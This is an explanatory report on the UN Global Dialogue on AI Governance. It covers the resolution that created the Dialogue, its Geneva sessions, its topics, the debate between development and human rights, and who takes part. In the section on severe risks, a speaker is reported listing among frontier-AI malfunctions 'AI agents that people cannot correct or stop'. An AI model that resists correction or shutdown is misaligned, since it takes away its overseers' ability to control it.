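# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: mandate, structure and working methods

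## What is the Global Dialogue, and how does its annual meeting work?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations meeting at which governments discuss the governance of artificial intelligence with businesses, civil society groups, academics and engineers. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The second will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Delegates give speeches, hear a scientific report and hold panel discussions, but they do not vote on rules or negotiate a treaty. The two ambassadors who chair the meeting afterwards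 write a summary of what they heard.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The proposal for the Dialogue came from an advisory body on AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the new bodies, the group's 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, called for a scientific panel and a dialogue that every country could join. The UN's concept note for the Dialogue's launch, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), reports that 118 countries were absent from all the prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

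In September 2024, world leaders took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. They agreed to create a panel and a dialogue, and left the working details to a negotiation the following year.

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led that negotiation as co-facilitators. They held an informal consultation on 17 January 2025, took written submissions from organisations in February, and on 19 March issued a "zero draft", the UN's name for the first full text in a negotiation. Delegations went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. Four revisions followed, the last on 17 July, and the resulting resolution has twelve paragraphs.

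The Assembly adopted the result without a vote, which means that no state asked for one. That same morning, the United States did request a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and then cast the only vote against it. The UN's press summary, United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes statements on the AI resolution from two blocs that supported it with rather different hopes. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said that the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on its priorities, above all capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence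 and the role of non-governmental participants.

Resolution 79/325 places no legal duty on any state. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can generally only make recommendations to governments. Its decisions do take effect inside the UN, where it can create bodies, give the Secretary-General tasks and set the budget. In the resolution, the Assembly therefore "establishes" the Dialogue, "requests" support from the Secretary-General and "invites" its own President to appoint chairs. Only paragraph 11 asks anything of states directly, and there the Assembly "encourages" them, along with companies and foundations, to support the work with voluntary contributions. No government has to attend, report or change its laws. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

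The resolution also created the Dialogue's scientific counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. Each year the members synthesise existing research into one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which they present at the Dialogue. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may set out the evidence on a risk but do not tell governments which policy to adopt. The first members took up their posts in February 2026 and elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa to lead them.

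### Two days beside a larger event

Under paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It takes place "in the margins of" an existing UN conference or meeting, which in UN usage means that it has its own agenda and chairs but shares the larger meeting's city and roughly its dates.

Paragraph 5 also requires each Dialogue to include a multi-stakeholder plenary meeting with a high-level governmental segment. This means sessions for all participants, with a part set aside for ministers and heads of government. ("Stakeholders" are the participants other than governments.) The Panel must present its annual report, and there must be thematic discussions on narrower subjects such as human rights or access to computing power.

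The Assembly gave no reason for attaching the Dialogue to other events, but the practical advantage is probably that many of the relevant people are already in town and small delegations avoid a second trip. The chairs of the first Dialogue also saw the larger event as a source of ideas. In March 2026, they suggested to the organisers of a UN forum on science and technology that the forum hold sessions on AI whose results could feed into preparations for the Dialogue (United Nations, *Co-Chairs remarks*, 2026).

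Paragraph 6 sets out where the Dialogue "will initially be held", naming host events for only two years. For 2026 the Assembly chose the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, run every year by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, and for 2027 the multi-stakeholder forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, known as the STI Forum, in New York. If the alternation between Geneva and New York continues, a third Dialogue in 2028 would return to Geneva, alongside an event not yet named. But a third Dialogue is not certain, because the Assembly may reconsider the whole arrangement at its high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, four months after the New York meeting. The UN's FAQ wrongly describes that meeting and the review as coinciding, because the Assembly session that will conduct the review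 does not open until September.

The Geneva Dialogue was scheduled "in the margins" of the Summit and overlapped with it by one day. The ITU invited participants to the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July and the Summit from 7 to 10 July, both at the Palexpo exhibition centre. The annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process on internet and digital policy, was held the same week.

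### The Co-Chairs

Two Co-Chairs run each Dialogue. Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints them for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The Assembly tasked them with identifying the main topics and drafting a summary.

The Co-Chairs cannot commit any government to anything, but they have more discretion over the meeting and its summary than the resolution's wording suggests. The resolution lists seven topics, and the 2026 Co-Chairs decided how to group them for discussion. They also drew up the timetable, because the General Assembly did not set an order of business. Because states do not negotiate or adopt the summary, the Co-Chairs decide what goes into it.

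The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, appointed Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN in New York, as co-chairs for 2026. The appointment letter, United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025), is dated 31 October 2025. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tammsaar told reporters in Geneva that the two had worked for 248 days to make the Dialogue happen, which is exactly the time between the letter and the opening.

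Their successors are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They were appointed on 16 October 2026, which leaves them 199 days to prepare, seven weeks less than the first pair had. They also have more to do, because paragraph 8 gives only the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue the job of leading consultations in which governments are to agree on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. López told the same reporters that what happened between Geneva and New York would depend on the next two Co-Chairs.

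### Two meetings in 2025 that were not the first Dialogue

The UN held a ceremonial launch for the Dialogue before its first session. In paragraph 6, the Assembly provided for the launch to take place during its high-level week, when heads of state and government gather in New York each September. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* confirms that it took place on 25 September 2025. In the *Secretary-General's remarks* that day, Guterres presented the Dialogue as the policy pillar of a wider UN effort on AI, with science and capacity as the other two.

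The launch was a three-hour afternoon of speeches, according to the plan in the concept note. The President of the Assembly chaired it because there were no Co-Chairs until five weeks later. Each delegation had three minutes, or five if it spoke for a group of states, after which the microphone cut out automatically. Speakers from outside government took their turns among the states. These speeches were similar to the first of the three components of a regular Dialogue. The launch did not include the other two, a scientific report and thematic discussions. The Panel could not provide a report because it had no members yet, and the UN opened its call for candidates that same day.

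The other meeting is easier to confuse with the Dialogue because their names are almost the same. On 10 July 2025, nearly seven weeks before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva as part of that year's AI for Good Summit. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) describes it as the second in the ITU's own annual series. It also had two co-chairs, a telecoms regulator from the United Arab Emirates and France's special envoy for AI, who published a summary. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) set out ten points, including transparency, technical standards and the governance of computing power. That statement has no standing under resolution 79/325. The ITU treated it as separate, writing in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that it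 "could provide a valuable input" to the new UN meeting. The two meetings are also hard to tell apart because the UN one opened a year later in the same city, alongside the same summit, with the ITU helping to organise it.

### Geneva, session by session

The Co-Chairs' first timetable, the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, is undated, but civil society groups linked to it on 16 April 2026 in an open letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By July the Co-Chairs had rearranged most of it. The July times below are in Geneva time. They come from the UN's programmes for Monday morning (UN Web TV's *Opening Sessions*) and Tuesday afternoon (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*), and from the list in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue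 on AI Governance* for the other sessions.

| Session | April draft | July programme | Component under paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony | Mon 9:00–9:30 | Mon 8:30–9:30 | None |
| Presentation by the Panel | Mon 11:30–12:30 | Mon 9:30–10:30 | Panel's report |
| Governmental segment | Mon 9:30–10:30 and 16:30–18:00 | Mon 10:30–12:30 and Tue 15:00–16:30 | Plenary, governmental segment |
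| Multi-stakeholder segment | Mon 10:30–11:30 | Mon 12:30–13:30 | Plenary |
| First two thematic discussions, in parallel | Mon 14:30–16:30 | Mon 15:00–17:00 | Thematic discussions |
| Last two thematic discussions, in parallel | Tue 10:30–12:30 | Tue 9:00–12:00 | Thematic discussions |
| Other AI governance initiatives | Tue 9:00–10:30 | Tue 13:30–15:00 | Plenary |
| Closing exchange, "Dialogue of Dialogues" | Tue 14:30–17:30 | Tue 16:30–18:00 | Plenary |
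| Closing ceremony | Tue 17:30–18:00 | Tue 18:00–18:30 | None |

The end time of Monday's thematic discussions is uncertain. The Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists it as 18:00, which would make the discussions as long as Tuesday's.

The most visible change from the April draft is that the Panel's scientists spoke before the ministers. In July they presented straight after the opening ceremony, whereas the draft had ministers starting their speeches two hours before the Panel's presentation. The new order better fits the idea of a policy discussion that starts from evidence. It probably made little practical difference, since the Panel had already released its report on 1 July and delegations tend to write their statements in advance.

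The government segment also grew from two and a half hours to three and a half, but time was still tight. With the three-minute limit used at the 2025 launch and no pauses, there would have been room for 70 statements, while hearing all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours. The list of speakers did not fit into Monday, so the chair resumed it on Tuesday afternoon, starting with Germany's digital minister. Tammsaar acknowledged the constraint, saying, "We can't do everything in 2 days because this was prescribed to us". According to the draft, stakeholders could follow this segment from the room and speak in the other sessions. At the launch, they had spoken in the same sequence as states.

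The title of the governmental segment also changed, from "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches" in April to "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches" by July. The July description added a reference to different national and regional contexts. These changes may have been a concession to governments wary of international AI governance, or just an attempt to make the heading more appealing.

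The closing exchange lost the most time. The Co-Chairs had planned a three-hour session in two parts on Tuesday afternoon, in which governments and stakeholders would review the thematic discussions together and "identify areas of convergence". In July, participants had ninety minutes to "reflect on key messages and practical perspectives". This was the only part of the meeting meant for comparing what people had said in different rooms, so the cut left more of that comparison for the Co-Chairs to make in their summary.

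The Co-Chairs grouped the resolution's seven topics into four clusters, each with its own thematic session. A government representative and a stakeholder jointly chaired each session. Each was planned to open with short introductions, some by Panel members, followed by a moderated panel discussion and remarks from the floor. López and Tammsaar (2026) explained in a June letter that people who wanted to speak had to sign up beforehand, states through the UN's online system and stakeholders through a web form. Because the sessions ran two at a time, a one-person delegation could attend only half of them.

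On Tuesday afternoon, officials from the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN Development Programme also launched an expanded version of the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory of more than 1,000 UN projects on AI. Resolution 79/325 does not mention this item. The ITU's deputy head said that states had asked UN agencies, in a separate text on the information society, to map their AI training and fellowships and report the results to the Dialogue. Within a year of its creation, the Dialogue had therefore gained the small additional role of receiving these reports.

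### Why the Panel's report was preliminary

The programme listed the Panel's session as the presentation of its "annual report", but Bengio and Ressa presented a *Preliminary Report*, most likely because the Panel had little time. It first met on 3 March 2026, and Guterres introduced the finished report on 1 July at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Its 40 members therefore had just under four months to organise themselves, review the research and agree on a text. Bengio told delegates that the experts had come together "very quickly over the last few months", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Ressa described the contents as the minimum on which all 40 agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

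Although the time was short, the UN appears to count this report as the one paragraph 5 required for 2026, since on its Dialogue page it calls the report for New York the Panel's "next annual report". The report also kept to the non-prescriptive mandate. Bengio said that it made no specific policy recommendations and that these were for the delegates to work out, though he gave his own opinion that the present course of AI development was "seriously dangerous". Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, described the report as the start of an ongoing body of work. The Panel has ten months between presenting this report and presenting the next one at the New York Dialogue.

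## Which topics may the Dialogue discuss, and what is excluded?

Delegates may discuss almost any aspect of governing civilian AI. The General Assembly listed seven topics in paragraph 4 but did not limit the Dialogue to them, and it excluded only military AI.

### Two aims and seven topics

In paragraph 4, the UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue two aims. One is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate that UN members set for 2030. The other is to close digital divides between and within countries. The list of topics that follows includes safety and human rights, though neither is among the aims. Most of the examples below come from the Geneva session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which has an automatic transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*.

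- **(a) Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems.** This includes testing, protection against attack and the quality of training data. Latvia's delegate described filtering out millions of articles from a disinformation network while gathering data for a language model.
- **(b) Capacity gaps.** These are shortages of skills, applications and computing power in developing countries. Costa Rica's minister said that the United States and China held about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.
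- **(c) Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications.** Latvian has two million speakers, and its delegate said that using AI in small languages takes several times as many tokens, the units of text for which companies usually charge.
- **(d) Interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches.** The question here is whether different countries' rules can work together. A speaker from the IT company Infosys said that "transparency" means explainable models in one international standard, but logs and other evidence in the EU's AI Act.
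- **(e) Human rights.** At a preparatory meeting on 14 May, the EU (2026) raised the danger that AI surveillance poses to journalists and human rights defenders.
- **(f) Transparency, accountability and human oversight.** The Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, wants people to be able to trace and contest an automated decision to hold a parcel.
- **(g) Open-source software, open data and open AI models.** Latvia cited TildeOpen, an openly available model that it said works equally well in more than 30 languages.

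These topics are examples, because the words "including with regard to" introduce the list. Paragraph 7 supports this reading, since it leaves the Co-Chairs to identify each Dialogue's main topics.

Subjects that are not listed can still enter the Dialogue, as the environment did. The G77, a bloc of developing countries, complained in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay's delegation delivered on 8 April, that the environmental impacts of AI did not fit any planned session. It wanted delegates to consider data centres' use of energy and water, and the mining of minerals for AI. The EU agreed in May that the subject belonged in the Dialogue, as part of its "general SDG-oriented mandate". Guterres then used part of his opening speech to call on AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints, according to the UN's *Secretary-General,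 at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. But the environment never got its own session. After the meeting, five civil society coalitions used the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to ask for it to be a priority in New York.

### Paragraph 9 and capacity-building

Topic (b) lets delegates discuss capacity-building, and paragraph 9 deals with what UN agencies might do afterwards. The Assembly "encourages" them to take account of the Dialogue's and the Panel's work when they carry out research, map needs, report on progress and provide "tailored assistance". For example, if several small states said in New York that they had nobody able to test medical AI, the World Health Organization could adjust its training but would not have to.

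Paragraph 9 also provides no money, because agencies are to act "within their respective mandates and resources". The Dialogue can therefore influence capacity-building but cannot run or fund it. A proposed Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power, is a separate project. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund.

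### How the list changed during the negotiations

The UN General Assembly's revision 2 had only six topics. Topic (b) was just "capacity gaps", and the revision had no paragraph on capacity-building.

In revision 3 of the UN General Assembly draft, topic (b) grew to 41 words, with references to high-performance computing and access to AI applications. The co-facilitators also added topic (g), on open-source software, data and models, and a first version of paragraph 9. The drafts do not record who proposed these changes, but they fit the demands of the G77, which had prioritized capacity-building. The longer topic (b) also set a limit by referring to the use of "existing" UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms rather than the creation of new ones.

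The first version of paragraph 9 was stronger than the final one. It began with "decides" and stated that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute", together with UN agencies, to international cooperation on capacity-building. In UN General Assembly revision 4, the verbs became "stresses" and "encourages", and the agencies only had to consider the two bodies' contributions.

Revision 4 also changed topic (f) from human oversight of AI systems "in compliance with international law" to oversight "in a manner that complies with international law". The old phrase could describe either the AI systems or the oversight. The new one more clearly describes how governments and companies exercise oversight, so a state could cite it to argue that an order to disclose a model's training data, for example, must respect treaties. The difference is probably small, and the drafts contain no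 explanation for it.

The military exclusion changed more. In revision 2, "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact. In revision 3, it also described the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. By revision 4, the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" were all "limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly kept that wording. It appears in the preamble, which gives the background to a resolution's decisions, but it leaves little doubt that states wanted to exclude military AI.

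### The four clusters of 2026

The table shows how the Co-Chairs sorted the seven topics into the four clusters. It also compares the titles in the UN draft that governments discussed on 8 April with those on the UN's Dialogue page in May.

| Topics | Cluster title in April | Cluster title in May |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | AI opportunities and implications: societal, cultural and economic dimensions | AI opportunities and implications: social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions |
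| (b), (g) | Bridging AI divides: capacity-building, access and digital foundations | Unchanged |
| (a), (d) | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: responsible and interoperable approaches | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches |
| (e), (f) | Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight | Unchanged |

Both changes brought the titles closer to paragraph 4. The title of the implications cluster again includes all six adjectives from topic (c), and the safety cluster's title no longer includes "responsible", which does not appear in paragraph 4. The Co-Chairs seem to have reverted to wording that every state had already accepted, which made the titles harder to object to.

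The same caution may explain why the EU failed to change the human rights title. On 8 April, the EU (2026) proposed a title that paired respect for human rights with a responsible, "human-centric approach" to AI throughout its life cycle. In May, it objected, without success, to the cluster's grouping of human rights with transparency, accountability and oversight. It argued that the Co-Chairs should not put them "on a same footing", because human rights are binding legal obligations, whereas the other three are mainly procedural and technical safeguards that help to enforce those rights.

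The July title of the governmental segment differed even more from the draft. It put "the benefits of AI for all" first and dropped the word "governance". In April, the G77 had wanted a stronger focus on development, and the EU had asked why the Co-Chairs placed interoperability, the subject of one cluster, above the other three. The new title reflected much of what the G77 wanted but did less to address the EU's concern, because it kept the word "interoperable".

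### Where do severe risks fit?

None of the seven topics mentions catastrophic harm or the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. The Panel nevertheless warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through misuse, as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Topic (a), on safe and secure systems, would be the obvious place for a government to discuss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

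In his opening speech in Geneva, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The next morning, according to the UN transcript, the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, an annual scientific review, told the session on topics (a) and (d) that frontier risks "cannot be dismissed as speculative concerns". The lead writer divided them into misuse, such as help with bioweapons; malfunctions, such as AI agents that people cannot correct or stop; and wider effects on society.

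France's delegate told the session that models were already being withdrawn from the market as too dangerous, and called for work on independent evaluation before release. A Panel member from Australia's science agency suggested that governments set a risk threshold above which nobody may deploy a system.

The mandate therefore leaves room for severe risks, but they had to share the session with other topics. Because the Co-Chairs had paired safety with interoperability, both moderated panels were largely about making different countries' rules and tests compatible. Some participants also had other priorities. The director of WITNESS, a human rights group, argued that people instinctively "reach for catastrophic risk" when they talk about safety, although the most widespread harms, deepfakes and doubt about what is real, were already here.

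In their closing remarks, the session's co-leads, Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, listed shared standards, incident reporting and independent testing among their main points. At the start, Finlay had quoted Guterres's call and asked for precautionary action on "the most severe risks". At the end, she called for a "shared minimum baseline" built on existing commitments and did not mention frontier systems. Neither co-lead mentioned bioweapons or loss of control in the closing remarks.

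The clusters also split up the discussion of severe risks. Misuse fits most naturally under topic (a), keeping control of AI agents under topic (f), and broad economic disruption under topic (c). These topics were in three different clusters, two of which met at the same time. The resolution would not prevent the Co-Chairs for 2027 from putting severe risks into a single session.

### Where does the military exclusion begin?

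The boundary is hard to apply to dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) notes, for example, that AI can help to run a power grid but can also probe it for weaknesses. The Dialogue can clearly discuss how a utility should protect itself and how to stop criminals from using such a tool. An army's plan to use the same model against an enemy's grid is outside the mandate. The Assembly defined the limit by "domain" and "purposes", so it depends on how someone uses a model rather than what the model can do.

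Speakers in Geneva still raised military and security uses of AI. Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but added that "AI does not respect that line". He called for international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In the safety session, South Africa's delegate noted that AI was entering defence and national security, and Pakistan's asked for human oversight "in both civilian and security domain". The UN transcript records no objection from the chairs to either remark, and the resolution contains no procedure for ruling such comments out of order. The exclusion will probably matter more when governments negotiate common understandings, because any state could then cite it as grounds for deleting a sentence.

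Some of the prohibitions civil society has proposed are within the Dialogue's scope, and others are outside it. The five coalitions in the Global Network Initiative report asked the Co-Chairs to name uses of AI that would warrant a ban or moratorium. Their examples included biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, systems that "enable lethal force", and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

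Most of these are civilian matters, but lethal force can be civilian or military. The Dialogue could discuss a police force's use of an armed AI robot under human rights, because that use is outside the military domain, but an army's use of the same robot in combat is outside the mandate. A general ban on AI that enables lethal force would cover both uses, so the Co-Chairs could take up only part of the proposal. The last item also covers both civilian and military matters. A public chatbot that gives a terrorist instructions for a bioweapon is a civilian product with a safety problem, while a state's own weapons programme is military.

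The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that AI in warfare and in domestic surveillance were both "largely missing" from the Geneva meeting. The mandate explains only the absence of warfare, since surveillance by police or other civilian authorities falls within topic (e) and any government could have raised it at length.

### Development first, or human rights first?

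Governments disagreed more about which permitted topics mattered most. In its July 2026 statement in Geneva, the G77 described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". It argued that AI will improve health, farming or schools in poorer countries only if they have the infrastructure, money, skills and technology to use it, all of which are now concentrated elsewhere. It accepted that transparency and human oversight were essential, but said many countries need concrete support before they can put such principles into practice. It wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, technology and finance.

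The bloc also thinks some barriers are political. In April, it asked delegates to discuss "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority. The G77 statement of 8 May 2026 referred more broadly to measures that "restrict technology flows" and could widen the gap.

The EU told the Geneva meeting that its approach was "grounded in international human rights law". It argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that without adoption there will be no innovation. In May, it had also argued that human rights law could give countries with different systems a common reference point and help prevent companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

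*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared the Geneva statements. It found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human-centric AI based on human rights law. The G77's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the post found no reference to human rights in the statements of Türkiye and Japan. It concluded that a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions".

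The division is real, but probably narrower than this comparison suggests. Uruguay was on both sides, delivering the G77's statement and referring to human rights in its own. Japan's omission does not fit a simple split between rich and poor countries. Two months earlier, in its statement of 13 May 2026, the G77 had called for AI that "respects human rights" and for stronger accountability for technology companies. The EU had described capacity-building as a "cornerstone" of AI governance. Australia and the G77 both used the phrase "one-size-fits-all" to reject a single model for every country.

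The harder disagreement is over what governments should have to do. The EU wants a baseline of "shared binding principles", and in April it asked for a follow-up mechanism to make human rights commitments measurable at national level. The G77 stresses national sovereignty and does not want interoperability to "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". It also wants commitments on finance and technology transfer, where richer states would bear most of the obligations.

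Paragraph 4 gives the G77 a slight advantage, because development and digital divides are the Dialogue's stated aims while human rights are only one of its topics. The EU tried to offset this in April by suggesting that the Co-Chairs frame the whole meeting around the public interest, with human rights alongside the two existing aims. In July, the five civil society coalitions similarly asked governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". The three legal scholars were more hopeful of actual commitments on universal access to AI and the ability to govern it, which they identified as the recurring theme of the Geneva statements.

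## Who takes part, who organises the meetings and who pays?

Every UN member state can send a delegation to the Dialogue. Stakeholders can also attend if they register on behalf of an organisation. Four UN bodies run the meeting with staff and money they already have, and donors pay for some people from developing countries to travel. No figure for the Dialogue's total cost appears to have been published.

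### What the resolution guarantees to stakeholders

Paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's resolution describes the Dialogue as "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and paragraph 5 adds the multi-stakeholder plenary. Co-Chairs who invited only states would therefore be departing from the resolution.

The Assembly did not define which stakeholders are "relevant", set an accreditation procedure, or reserve any seats or speaking time for stakeholders. It also gave them no vote, which matters little at the meeting because governments do not vote there either. It will matter more in the consultations on common understandings, where only governments have to agree.

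The organisers therefore had to write the admission rules themselves. For the Geneva meeting, the United Nations required stakeholders to be both accredited and registered, and admitted nobody in a purely personal capacity. Registration closed on 25 June, eleven days before the opening. The United Nations told latecomers to write to the Joint Secretariat, the group of UN bodies that organises the Dialogue, which would consider exceptional requests one by one. Governments took part through their missions to the UN.

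Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, rates the Dialogue "partly open". This is the middle of three grades and applies to processes with "medium barriers" to meaningful participation.

### Who could speak, and when

Stakeholders could only listen to the governmental segment, which took up about a quarter of the working programme in Geneva. They spoke alongside governments in the multi-stakeholder segment, the four thematic discussions, the session on other AI governance initiatives and the closing "Dialogue of Dialogues".

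Speakers who shared the floor did not always respond to one another. The programme listed the closing session as a "moderated plenary exchange", but the United Nations transcript of the session's final part is a series of prepared statements. Chile's science minister spoke about renewable energy for computing. The head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership, then described a chatbot made entirely of open-source parts, and Russia's deputy digital minister presented Russian language models. None of them replied to the previous speaker. In the closing ceremony, López said she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers.

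According to the United Nations, the 59 side events brought in about 100 additional speakers and moderators.

### Consultations and written submissions

The consultations began in January 2026. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that the organisers held regional, thematic and virtual meetings with governments and stakeholders. An informal consultation for stakeholders took place on 18 March. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Submits Oral Inputs to the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) describes one contribution, which called for a more inclusive process with a firmer basis in human rights.

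The UN also collected written submissions until 30 April. More people could submit than attend, because individuals could send submissions without representing anyone. The UN counted 1,532 unique submissions. In an August post for the Global Network Initiative, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab reported that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group.

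As well as AI policy, the questions covered what would make the first Dialogue a success, how to structure it and which existing initiatives it should build on. The resolution puts a multinational AI company and a network of community radio stations in the same category, "stakeholders", which leaves much about their roles undefined. In its answers, CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, asked the organisers to treat civil society separately from other "non-state stakeholders", because these groups do not have equal power, access or influence.

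It is hard to tell how much difference the submissions made. The UN says they informed the agenda, but attributes the grouping of topics into four clusters to feedback from member states.

### Choosing the thematic co-leads

On 13 May, the Co-Chairs invited governments and stakeholders to apply to lead the four thematic discussions. The United Nations later moved the deadline to 28 May, and the Co-Chairs announced the results eleven days after that date.

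The Co-Chairs received 366 expressions of interest for eight places from almost 200 people and organisations, according to their published letter of 8 June. Many applicants must therefore have applied more than once, probably for different clusters. The Joint Secretariat initially analysed the applications, and the Co-Chairs then weighed relevance to the theme, expertise, seniority, gender, region and type of stakeholder.

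| Thematic discussion | Government co-lead | Stakeholder co-lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon | Rashid Khan, Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | Dominic Alexander Smith, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Human rights | Óscar López Águeda, Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

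All four government co-leads were ministers. Three came from developing countries but none from Asia, and two represented Costa Rica and Spain, the countries that had led the negotiations on the resolution. Khan was the only stakeholder from a company, and no co-lead came from a developer of frontier models.

The co-leads opened the sessions, helped to finalise the programmes, and helped to record the main points and possible follow-up. The titles caused some confusion because the original invitation was to "co-chair" the discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. After Geneva, civil society groups asked the organisers to clarify the role of each kind of chair.

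### How many people attended?

The best estimate of attendance is a little over 3,000 people, according to the United Nations, which also counts 163 national delegations and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a news item from a civil society project on digital policy, gives the same totals for participants and countries in its account of the Co-Chairs' summary.

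The higher figures probably count registrations. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 "registered participants" from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 member states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), then reported over 4,200 "participants" from more than 170 countries. If the lower figures count attendance, roughly 70% of those who registered came. The UN has not confirmed this explanation, but there is a similar gap between the two counts of organisations, 1,800 and just over 1,000.

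At an event just after the Dialogue, the Co-Chairs gave a lower figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). This figure is harder to explain, but it may have been an early count. The largest figure, 12,000 people from 177 countries, covers the whole week of digital meetings in Geneva, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

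Delegations from 163 countries attended, and about 30 UN members sent none. Aneja and Gupta noted the absence of the United States, describing it as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. Its absence matters more than most because many leading AI companies are American.

### What civil society asked for

In the open letter of 16 April, hosted by Derechos Digitales, 32 organisations asked the Co-Chairs to appoint a civil society liaison, who could also help with the summary. They wanted non-governmental participants to have at least half of the discussion time, in sessions where people could respond to one another. They also asked for documents at least seven working days in advance, help with visas, travel and internet access, and reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with each contribution. They argued that states had already accepted similar practices elsewhere in the UN.

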